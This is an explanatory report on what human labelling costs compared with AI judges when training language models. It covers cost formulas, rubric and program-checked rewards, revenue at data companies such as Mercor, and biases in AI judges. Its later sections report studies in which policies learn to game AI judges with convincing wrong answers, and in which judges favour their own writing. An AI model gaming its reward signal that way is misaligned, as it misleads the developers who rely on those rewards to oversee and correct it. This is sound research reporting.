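With AI feedback, the number of training comparisons, n, no longer affects human hours directly. For each task area, people spend s hours writing and revising the judge's instructions. They label v reference comparisons to test the judge, then check c of its verdicts in each round of training. Labelling effort becomes

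H = D × [s + k × t × (v + g × c)]

where D, k, t and g are still the number of areas, people per comparison, hours per judgement and rounds. The rest is a computing bill:

computing cost = D × n × g × q

where q is the price of one AI judgement, usually a few cents or less.

The developer in the earlier example needed 20,000 human hours for 200,000 comparisons, spread over 10 task areas and four rounds. Suppose the same developer uses an AI judge. It spends 100 hours per area on instructions, labels 1,000 reference comparisons and checks 250 verdicts per round. Three people at two minutes each take 0.1 hours per comparison, so each area needs

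100 + 0.1 × (1,000 + 4 × 250) = 300 hours

and all ten need 3,000. That saves 85% of the human work. The 200,000 AI judgements would cost $4,000 at two cents each.

The saving depends on how many comparisons the developer needs. AI feedback takes fewer human hours once the total number of comparisons in an area exceeds

s / (k × t) + v + g × c

In this example, the break-even point is 1,000 + 1,000 + 1,000, or 3,000 comparisons. A developer who needs only 2,000 would do better to have people judge them all. The inputs are invented, but under the formula each reference comparison or checked verdict raises the break-even point by one, so heavy checking delays the saving.

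Long tasks still require a lot of human work with an AI judge. If each judgement takes 2.7 hours, as in the earlier example of a 27-hour task, three people need a total of 8.1 hours per comparison. An area with 20,000 comparisons would then take 162,000 hours with human labels and 16,300 with the AI judge. The judge still saves 90% of the work, but the remaining human effort is 54 times as high as it was for two-minute judgements.

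AI feedback therefore weakens the link between labelling effort and the number of answers much more than the link between effort and the answers' difficulty. D still adds human work because each area needs its own instructions and reference labels. Both k and t still affect human effort whenever people label or check, and g matters because a changed policy may need new checks. If t grows in proportion to capability, human effort can still grow almost linearly, though from a lower level. A developer can avoid this by checking fewer verdicts or by making them quicker to check.

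Having people check fewer comparisons is risky. Bai and colleagues support AI supervision on the condition that the supervisor keeps pace with the model and stays aligned with people's goals. They also warn that needing less human feedback makes it easier to deploy models that people haven't thoroughly tested or observed. People who read thousands of answers may notice problems nobody asked them about, and the formula leaves out that benefit. Many systems still use some human supervision to maintain quality, according to Liu and colleagues' survey of RLHF.

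### Judges that reason at length

Some newer judges write far more reasoning before giving a verdict than Lee and colleagues' judge did. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the extra reasoning produces better policies. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9 in place of people. Smaller judges were then trained to predict those scores, either directly or after reasoning.

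Policies trained with the direct judges soon showed over-optimisation. Those trained with reasoning judges reached high scores from gpt-oss-120b itself, and longer reasoning worked better. But the successful policies had partly learned to game the judges, so these scores exaggerate their quality. Reasoning also takes a lot of compute. The judges ran on four machines with eight GPUs each, as many as the researchers used to train the policy.

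*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found nearly the opposite in creative writing. Reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size, but training with judges that gave only a verdict produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. When judge and policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961 points on an Elo-style scale. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end. Increasing the judge's size generally helped, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy.

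The two studies may conflict because their judges learned to reason in different ways. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that their reasoning judges needed to learn from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, not just from its scores. Raychev and colleagues' reference judge gave no reasoning, so their reasoning judges received rewards only for reaching the right verdict. The two studies also used different tasks and training algorithms. Both studies' main results rely on AI judges instead of human ratings.

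Reasoning adds computation to each judgement but doesn't much change the work people do. Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote the scoring rules, then added another after seeing attempts to trick the judges in the outputs of early policies. In the creative writing study, the human preferences came from votes on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, so the researchers didn't have to pay anyone to compare them.

### Rubric-based rewards

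A rubric divides one overall judgement into criteria that a judge can check separately. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculated the reward for an answer as

reward = total weight of the criteria it meets / total weight of all criteria

The researchers, from the data-labelling company Scale AI, gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a common mistake 0.9. Suppose a medical question has one criterion of each kind, and an answer meets all except the important one. The answer's reward is 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76. A version in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10 did better overall, though it is harder to see how the judge reached its score.

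Writing a rubric for each prompt can take a lot of work. Gunjal and colleagues used about 20,000 medical prompts and as many science prompts, each with 7 to 20 criteria. A generic rubric for every prompt did worse because it missed what particular questions required. If a person needed half an hour to write each rubric, the medical set alone would take about 10,000 hours.

Spending half an hour on a rubric could still be worthwhile. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a person who spent two minutes scoring each answer would need 32 minutes. At those speeds, the rubric saves time from the developer's first use of the prompt, and every later use saves more. Human effort then grows with the number of prompts rather than the number of answers.

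Gunjal and colleagues removed most of this work by having OpenAI models write the rubrics. They compared several methods by training on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, and testing on 1,000 others. A policy trained with the doctors' rubrics scored 34.8%. Training with AI-written rubrics worked about as well (35.9%) when the AI writing them could see a reference answer, but the score fell to 32.0% when it couldn't. A policy trained with a judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference answer scored only 23.9%.

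Most of the improvement therefore came from having a rubric for each prompt, whoever wrote it. Reference answers added a smaller gain, and stronger models can write some of them in place of people. The test still depended on doctors, because their rubrics determined what counted as a good answer.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports using AI for even more of the process. AI helped turn a constitution into a rubric, then wrote questions, candidate answers and grading examples, and scored the answers. People could concentrate on the overall aims and on reviewing the AI's output. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an intermediate approach, in which a system for open-ended questions takes its criteria from existing web pages.

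### Training on written policies

A written policy can also shape the training answers before anyone compares them. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes a 2024 method called deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about an entire written policy before it responds. *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) gives a simple version. A model first answers prompts that include the policy. The developer then fine-tunes a model to give the same answers without seeing the policy, so it has to learn the behaviour. Preference training follows.

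People mainly supply the policy, and AI can help with that too. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* describes how OpenAI used GPT-4 to test draft policies. The model labelled content according to the draft, explained where its labels differed from people's and suggested clearer wording. Human labels are especially useful here because a single disagreement can expose an ambiguous rule that would have affected thousands of AI labels. The paper's own system drafts whole policies from subject descriptions prepared by people.

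A longer policy still leaves some cases open. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) cites research showing that both human and AI annotators keep a lot of discretion even under a detailed specification. When the policy doesn't answer a question, the judge decides by default unless people find the case and add a rule.

### Rewards checked by program

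For some tasks, a program can replace the judge. It can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run code against tests, and give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. It amounts to using a rubric with a single criterion that software can check.

A common training method has the policy write several answers to the same problem, then compares each reward with the group average:

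signal = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight answers are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets a signal of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the successful approaches more likely without anyone having to read the answers.

People still supply problems with known answers or reliable tests, but they can reuse each problem for any number of attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) emphasises that the method works only where such checks exist. In their survey, Liu and colleagues add that the checks usually measure a narrow kind of quality and leave out tone, safety and helpfulness, among other things, so they treat the checks as a complement to RLHF. Rubrics can fill some of the gaps. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes one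 project that used program checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions, and the combination worked better than either alone. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a reasoning judge outperformed leading program-checked and RLHF baselines, even on mathematics and physics.

Program checks remove the person from each judgement, but developers still need a continuing supply of problems that the current model solves only some of the time. If all eight of its answers to a problem are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. If people write the problems and their tests, human effort can still grow as models improve.

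## Where spending on human work has gone

Several companies that recruit people to train AI models had far higher revenue in 2026 than in 2024, even though AI judges became cheap and common in between. Revenue is the closest thing to a public record of labelling effort, but it measures money rather than hours, and some of that money pays for software, profit or AI-generated data.

### Labelling and compute in 2024

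Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimated that labelling in 2024 cost 3.1 times as much as the computing for the final training runs of that year's leading models. They added up revenue estimates for labelling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, and compared the total with reported training costs for models including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3. They also calculated that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold.

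The 88-fold figure can't describe the whole market. Scale alone had about $870 million in revenue in 2024, according to a Bloomberg report that Zhu and Kang quote. If the industry's total was $2 billion, 88-fold growth would mean it took in only $23 million in 2023, when Scale was already a large company. Zhu and Kang say the figure largely reflects the growth of Mercor, which reportedly went from $1 million to $100 million in annual revenue faster than any company before it. They don't expect such growth to continue.

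The 3.1 ratio is also uncertain. It uses labelling companies' revenue as a rough stand-in for the cost of labelling, and estimates of that revenue differ. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts Scale's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, at least 60% more than Bloomberg did. The revenue comes from all of a labelling company's customers, whereas the computing costs cover only a few models. But it leaves out labelling by developers' own staff.

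A more serious problem is that Zhu and Kang counted only the final training runs. They acknowledge leaving out the earlier experiments, which can cost a large developer much more than the final run.

They also looked at two smaller projects. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 140,000 examples and $500,000 of computing for its reinforcement learning. At an assumed $100 per example, human labels would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, which learned to write database queries, used 600 examples and $360 of computing. At the same price per example, human labels would have cost 167 times as much as the computing. Even at $10 per example, the labels would have cost more than the computing in both cases. But these are estimates of what human labels would have cost, and the developers may have obtained their examples more cheaply, for instance from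 other models.

### What data companies earned in 2026

The most detailed recent figures are for Mercor. The Information reported that the company had $614 million in revenue in the first half of the year, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build AI models, and Mercor paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors.

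According to the article, Mercor's revenue was up 70% on a year earlier and exceeded its revenue for all of 2025. Unless revenue fell in late 2025, both can be true only if the 70% compares half of 2026 with all of 2025. Revenue for 2025 would then be about $361 million, and average monthly revenue would have risen 3.4-fold.

Two-thirds of $614 million is $409 million. Mercor has reported average pay of between $86 and $111 an hour at different times in 2026. At those rates, $409 million pays for 3.7 to 4.8 million hours, or roughly 4,000 people working full time for six months. Many more people are involved, because most work part time. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) claims a network of more than five million experts, but Mercor has said that only about 30,000 work on its platform in a given week.

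The hours have been growing quickly. In February, Mercor was paying contractors more than $1.5 million a day, according to Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), which cites Business Insider. By June, its annualized revenue was $2 billion, so if two-thirds still went to contractors, they were getting about $3.7 million a day. Mercor's claimed average hourly rate rose by only about a fifth between January and May, so most of the increase in total pay probably went to extra hours.

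Part of this growth came from Mercor and its rivals taking over some of Scale's work. After Meta's 2025 deal with Scale, several other AI developers largely stopped using Scale because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were buying, as Kourabi and Patel explain. Developers have also been hiring their own labellers, and that spending doesn't appear in any of these revenues.

Revenue can also grow without more human work. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports that a smaller company, micro1, increased its gross annual revenue from $100 million to $500 million in eight months. Software now produces some of its data, such as descriptions of videos, without human involvement, and micro1 can sell the same data to several customers at a gross margin of 80–90%. Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025, and 茄子 reports that the company expects 56% by 2030. At that margin, at most 44% of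 revenue could go to contractors, so Mercor could increase its revenue by half from the 2026 level without paying for more labour.

Chinese developers buy from the same companies. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with US labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. The estimate comes from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The revenues above already include some of this money.

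Computing costs have grown at least as fast. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, up from $1.20 billion a year earlier. Mercor's revenue from all the model companies it serves was about $560 million in the same six months, less than a tenth of Anthropic's spending on computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that total computing costs are growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, so the 1.3-fold growth in Zhu and Kang's comparison is a poor guide to developers' current spending.

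The cheapest kind of labelling has fared badly. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, paid people small sums for simple tasks such as judging the mood of a sentence. In July 2026 Amazon closed it to new customers but said existing ones could keep using it (Сизов, 2026, *Amazon припинить приймати нових клієнтів для Mechanical Turk*). By late August, TechSpot's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years* (2026) reported that the whole service would shut on 30 September. AI can do many of these tasks for a fraction of a cent, but the platform also had other problems. A 2023 analysis found that 33–46% of its workers were using language models to do their tasks, and users complained of bots and fraud.

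### From comparisons to simulated workplaces

The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for an investigation published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). It attributes the change in labelling to the limits of training on people's ratings, which made chatbots good at sounding clever but not reliable enough for much professional work. Programming was an exception because software can test whether code runs. To get a similar check for law, finance or advertising, developers began paying professionals to write down exactly what makes a piece of work good.

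One person may now write a rubric, another grade the rubric, and a third write an ideal answer that satisfies it. Some workers write out every step towards an answer as if they were a chatbot thinking aloud. Others write "stumpers", requests that the current model fails. In world-building, teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers act out a project from their profession and produce a hundred or more documents for a model to work with. One team played a mining company deciding whether to move into data centres.

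Developers call the simulated workplace an environment. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for a newsletter published by the research group Epoch AI, found that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each, and a few complex programming tasks cost $20,000. The environment costs extra. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year.

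Only some of this money pays for new expert labour. OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied websites, according to Kourabi and Patel, and can reuse them to train later models. Developers can also turn existing software into tasks automatically, by taking a past bug fix and asking the model to make the same tests pass. DeepSeek trained one of its models on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from the software-sharing site GitHub, where programmers had already done the human work for other reasons.

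People still compare answers. In GDPval, an OpenAI test covering 44 occupations, experts choose between a model's work and a professional's. One writer in Dzieza's investigation went from writing rubrics to rating ordinary chatbot conversations for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions.

### One task, from brief to training signal

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mercor's experts made 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Each project starts with a brief, such as helping a wellness company choose which foreign markets to enter. Experts play the partners, analysts and customer, and spend five to ten days exchanging emails, doing research and writing the reports. The finished project, called a world, contains 166 files on average and supports 14 or 15 tasks.

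An expert then writes a task that a model can complete only by using those files. One task is to calculate a company's price–earnings ratio to two decimal places, which requires finding the share price in a valuation model and the earnings in the annual accounts. The expert tests drafts on leading AI agents to check that the task is hard enough, then writes an ideal answer and a rubric with about four criteria. Other experts review the result. Experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks did a fifth of them from scratch. They took an average of 1.37 hours per task and found minor problems in one task in ten.

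Next, an agent attempts the task, and an AI judge decides whether the result meets each criterion. The share of criteria met can serve as the training reward.

Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes training Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, on 1,928 other tasks made in the same way. The model attempted each task 16 times per pass through the set, or nearly 31,000 attempts in all. After training, its success rate on the original 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. The researchers also had to repair faulty tools and grading software before they started. For a smaller model, those repairs alone raised the average score from 22.74% to 28.69%, about as much as a pass of training would have. A developer's own staff often do this kind of work, so it doesn't show up in the revenue of data companies.

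The human time spent on each attempt depends on how often the developer reuses the task. If a team of five spends seven and a half days building a world, that is 300 hours, or about 21 per task. Writing the task and its rubric might take another four hours. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, says that a typical training run uses a task perhaps a couple of times. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, its founders Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assume 64 attempts per use and five uses over the task's lifetime.

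| How the developer uses the task | Attempts graded | Criteria checked | Human time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass with 16 attempts | 16 | 64 | 94 minutes |
| Two passes with 16 attempts | 32 | 128 | 47 minutes |
| Five uses with 64 attempts | 320 | 1,280 | 5 minutes |

A developer can therefore use one expert task to grade between a few dozen and a few hundred attempts. The developer would need the world and the prompt even if people graded everything, so AI feedback saves less than it might appear from the table. If a person could grade an attempt in ten minutes, 32 attempts would take just over five hours and 320 would take 53. After subtracting four hours of writing, the saving would be about one hour in the first case and 49 in the second.

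The figure of 25 hours per task may be too high for most tasks. If a task sells for $200 to $2,000 and two-thirds of that goes to people earning $90 an hour, the money pays for only 1.5 to 15 hours of work. A seller can also spread the cost of an expensive task over several customers, and Mercor sold the 1,928 training tasks as ready-made data.

Erdil and colleagues argue that buying cheap tasks can lose money because each task is reused so many times. If each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, 320 attempts cost $2,400 in computing, so a badly made $100 task can waste far more than it saves. They predict that developers will raise spending on tasks and computing in proportion. Their company sells expensive tasks and so stands to gain from this view, but the spending figures for 2026 don't contradict it.

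Tasks also become less useful for training as models improve. According to Barber and Denain, a developer may drop a task once a model succeeds at it about 70% of the time, and look for harder ones. The best agent completed 24.0% of the APEX-Agents tasks in January 2026, and Mercor later listed a top score of 82.4%. Clearer instructions may explain some of the increase, since Mercor (2026) says they raised scores in a revised version. Even so, many tasks that were hard at the start of the year would have been of little use for training the best models by the end of it. Weaker models can still learn from them, but a leading developer needs new ones.

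Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) of Mercor report that training on fewer than 1,000 tasks nearly doubled an open model's score. They argue that more data would keep helping because the score rose in a nearly straight line. But that line tracks the score over the course of training, not across training sets of different sizes, so it is weak evidence against the diminishing returns that other researchers have found.

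### Deadlines, cancellations and label quality

Tight deadlines can lead contractors to use AI for work sold as human, without the buyer knowing. In Dzieza's investigation, a retail expert's time limit for each stumper fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the software that monitored her work, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that they would fail, and had another chatbot make it sound more human. Data companies forbid this because they sell human expertise, but their staff describe a constant struggle to keep AI text out. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the hard part was motivating contractors and checking that they weren't just using language models.

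Some labour also goes unrecorded because of deadlines. A television writer working for Mercor stopped the clock while he read instructions and kept working unpaid when a task overran, because slow colleagues tended to disappear from the project. A manager who uses the recorded hours to set the next deadline will set it too short. According to Bianet, Scale agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid time waiting for tasks.

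Sudden cancellations waste what people have learned. One writer's first project stopped two days after she started, and managers cancelled it a few days later. A later project was almost the same but paid $8 an hour less and required her to find tasks the model failed at, in the same amount of time. Bianet describes a communications expert whose project tripled its workforce while the grading rules kept changing and team leaders rarely answered questions. Her work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks, and she left.

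These conditions are almost the opposite of those in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work, where researchers and labellers were in close contact. The workers' accounts don't include measurements of label quality, and people with complaints may be keener to talk to journalists. Still, workers are unlikely to apply a criterion consistently if they have just joined a project, can't find out what the criterion means and lose money by taking longer.

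### What happened to the labour AI feedback saved

AI feedback may have saved little labour overall and instead moved people from judging answers to harder work, such as building tasks. Or it may have cut the labour needed for each gain in capability, while developers wanted so many more gains that total labour still rose.

Rising spending is compatible with all of these, but it is evidence against the simplest form of decoupling, in which cheap AI judges lead developers to buy less human work. Some developers may have bought less, but if this were widespread, the large data companies would be unlikely to be growing as they are.

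The evidence is most direct for the move to harder work, because both the job descriptions and the prices have changed. AI judges also clearly took over a lot of grading. Vidgen and colleagues tested eight agents with eight attempts per task, which required about 125,000 grades. At two minutes each, people would have needed nearly 4,200 hours. An AI judge did the grading instead, and experts supplied 747 labels to check it. Not all of the 4,200 hours count as saved, because without a cheap judge the researchers would probably have run fewer attempts rather than pay for so much grading on one benchmark.

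The public figures are not enough to establish whether labour per unit of capability fell. Mercor's average monthly revenue was 3.4 times as high in the first half of 2026 as in 2025. At its recent rate, METR's time horizon would have grown 5.7-fold in the nine months between the midpoints of those periods, so revenue per unit of capability fell by about 40%. But Bianet reports that Mercor's annualised revenue rose 2.6-fold in the four months to June, from $760 million to $2 billion. The time horizon would have grown only 2.2-fold in that time, so revenue per unit of capability rose by about a fifth. Measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index instead, it would have risen steeply in both periods. Mercor is also a poor measure of the industry because it is a single company that is taking customers from its rivals.

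Foody, who runs Mercor, argues that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models become more capable. He points out that the US has more than 800 occupations, each with kinds of work on which nobody has yet tested a model. He has an interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible as long as developers keep entering new fields. If he is right, growth comes mainly from the number of task areas, D.

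## When an AI judge can be trusted

Bai and colleagues give two conditions for AI supervision, that the judge keeps pace with the model and that it stays aligned with people's goals. A judge can meet one and fail the other. A very capable judge that favours long answers will train the policy to write needlessly long ones, and a judge that is aligned with people's goals can still approve a faulty proof because it can't follow the argument.

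A good test score is only temporary evidence that either condition holds. Bai and colleagues had 221 comparisons that tested whether a model could pick the better of two answers. By 2022, models were getting well over 90% of them right, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones.

### What judges favour

AI judges may favour an answer for its formatting, its length, its position in the prompt or its resemblance to their own writing, and collecting more labels doesn't average these biases out.

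*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models released in 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers with essentially the same content, where a fair judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the version the bias would favour, minus the share on which it picks the other. A judge that picks the formatted answer 80% of the time, picks the plain one 10% of the time and calls a tie 10% of the time scores 0.70 for formatting bias.

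Soumik also measured how often the judges agreed with people on two public benchmarks. MT-Bench contains ordinary chatbot answers, while LLMBar contains pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. The arrows in the table show agreement before and after a combined correction, in which the judge scores each answer on five criteria, reasons step by step and repeats the comparison with the answers in reverse order.

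| Judge | Formatting bias | Length bias | Agreement on MT-Bench | Agreement on LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 66.0% → 65.5% | 83.5% → 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 63.5% → 71.0% | 80.0% → 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 58.0% → 69.5% | 74.0% → 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 65.0% → 69.5% | 66.5% → 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 65.0% → 65.7% | 73.4% → 65.3% |

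Formatting was the largest bias for every judge except Llama. Only Claude clearly preferred shorter answers. Some of the preference for formatting could be legitimate, because headings and bullet points can make an answer easier to read. But two people who judged 30 of the same pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every AI judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. That gap is wide, although it relies on only two annotators.

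Order bias, which worried earlier researchers most, was at most 0.04. Soumik measured it on pairs of identical answers, which shows whether a judge generally favours the first answer but not whether its verdict on a close pair changes with the order. When a win required Claude Sonnet 4 to pick the same answer in both orders, 32.8% of its MT-Bench comparisons ended in ties.

Those ties explain why the combined correction hurt some judges on LLMBar. One answer there is always clearly better, so a tie is always wrong. Reversing the order alone lowered agreement for all five judges on LLMBar, by 1.5 to 11 percentage points. Lee and colleagues' method of averaging the two results loses less, because if a judge strongly favours one answer in one order and neither in the other, the average still favours that answer. Asking the judge to reason step by step was the safest correction. It did not lower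 any judge's agreement on either benchmark, and it raised Claude's on LLMBar from 74% to 87%.

### Judges and their own answers

Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model that ranks its own answers highly may simply write better answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares how different judges rank the same answer. On a set of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements, yet Qwen still ranked them higher than the other judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were mostly responding to the text.

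Style may account for much of this self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections of story requirements from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. The judges showed no self-preference when they didn't know who had made a selection. When the researchers added labels, judges gave higher scores to selections marked as their own and lower scores to those marked as another's, whether or not the label was true. Developers should therefore hide authorship from judges, but they shouldn't expect that to remove a preference for familiar prose.

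Self-preference matters less in training than in contests between models. If both answers in a pair come from the same policy and the judge adds the same bonus to each, the bonus cancels, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between scores. The judge still prefers whichever answer reads more like its own, which gradually pulls the policy towards the judge's style. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges also favoured other models that behave like them, so choosing a judge from a different company may not be enough to avoid this bias.

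### Preferences that people share

The obvious remedy for a length bias is to estimate how much the judge likes length and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that the judge's verdicts can't supply that estimate. Suppose the judge's choice between A and B depends on

(qA − qB) + c × (xA − xB)

where q is an answer's true quality, x is its length and c is the strength of the bias. If c falls by some amount and the quality of every answer rises by that amount times its length, the total stays the same. A judge that picks a long answer over a short one 73% of the time may be seeing a real difference in quality of one point, or it may be adding a one-point bonus for length to two equally good answers. Both explanations predict the same verdicts. Xu and colleagues increased the number of comparisons 26-fold and gained no information at all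 about which was right.

Order bias is easier to isolate than length bias because a developer can show the judge the same two answers in both orders. To test for length bias, the developer can write a short and a long version of the same content, which Xu and colleagues found made the bias measurable. Without such a test, the developer needs trusted verdicts from another source, such as human labels.

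Without such evidence, a correction can remove something people want. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries that people have scored, people too tended to give longer summaries higher scores, and correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the method identified from 52% to 43%. By contrast, on one part of LLMBar, the judge GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 40% of the time, while people chose it 13% of the time. Correcting for length and formatting there raised the judge's agreement with people from 58% to 86%.

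Instructions to ignore a feature can also go too far, though they worked in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026). The researchers added citations and source labels to answers without changing their substance. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 picked the version with citations 85.8% of the time. Firm instructions to ignore citations removed this preference, and the judges still told right answers from wrong ones at least 93% of the time.

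In a further test, both answers in each pair reached the right conclusion, but one left out a step of the supporting evidence. Two annotators independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 pairs. GPT-5.5 preferred it every time with plain instructions, but only 2% of the time with the strictest ones, because it rated nearly all the other pairs as ties. Less extreme wording also lowered the rate, to 71.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79% for DeepSeek V4-Flash. A reward model trained on such labels would learn that the missing step doesn't matter.

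A two-step procedure avoided most of the loss. The judge first rewrote each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, evidence and omissions, then compared the records. It chose the better answer at least 96.5% of the time. The procedure cost more than five times as much as a single judgement, or about two cents per comparison when using GPT-5.5. A bias could return in the rewriting step, because deciding what an answer omits already requires judgement.

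Stronger judges may have fewer of the simple biases. Xu and colleagues tested fifteen models and found length bias mainly in the cheaper ones, but their samples for the best models were small. GPT-5.5's bias toward citations shows that a strong model can still have a large bias of another kind, so developers need to test the judge they plan to use.

### Mistakes that judges have in common

Asking several judges cancels the remaining errors well only if the judges make different mistakes. Language models may share mistakes because they learn from much of the same text and often from one another's output. If the shared text repeats a false claim about a drug dose, the policy may state it and a judge may accept it.

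Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two of ten judges. That sounds low, but the standard formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.21)

When n is 10, this comes to about 3.5, the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to 4.6 independent judges, and adding more could never raise that above 4.8. In up to 28% of the researchers' comparisons between systems, treating the judges as independent made one system look significantly better when the evidence didn't support it.

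The errors of the judge and the policy may overlap more as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or underlying architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as capability rises, and that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Replacing a weak judge with a strong one therefore reduces errors, but the policy may share a larger proportion of those that remain.

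Using a different type of judge doesn't necessarily avoid the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, general language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specially for checking rubrics, even when they reasoned at length. The cause could be shared training, unclear criteria, or disagreement among the people who set the reference grades.

### What training does to a judge's errors

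An AI judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers overstates its reliability during training, because a policy can over-optimise against the judge just as it can against a reward model.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers and train on the verdicts. The share of answers it passed rose from 72% to 94%, but only about 20% were right, both before and after training. The new wrong answers were slightly shorter and neatly laid out, with errors in the arithmetic. They also fooled judges that played no part in the training. A panel of three models from different companies, which passed an answer only if all three accepted it, passed 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44% before.

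Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the policy from reasoning before it answered. The pass rate can exceed true accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so a policy that is right 84% of the time can gain at most 16 points by fooling the judge. In a test at about that accuracy, the gap was under 9 points. The judge can therefore mislead a developer most on tasks that the policy usually gets wrong, which are also the tasks where the policy has most to learn.

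Changing how the judge worked fixed the problem in these experiments. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it saw the proposed answer and was told to recalculate it, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. The policy never learned to fool the judge when this method supplied the training reward. However, the method requires a judge that can solve the problem and a final answer it can match exactly, so it is less useful for essays or legal advice.

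Zhou used the same model as judge and policy, so it is unclear whether the policy could also have exploited a better judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies against judges of different sizes. The strongest of the main judges, with 7 billion parameters, accepted an answer with an addition error. The answer correctly calculated 5 + 3 = 8 and 8 + 20 = 28 pictures, but then gave the total of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

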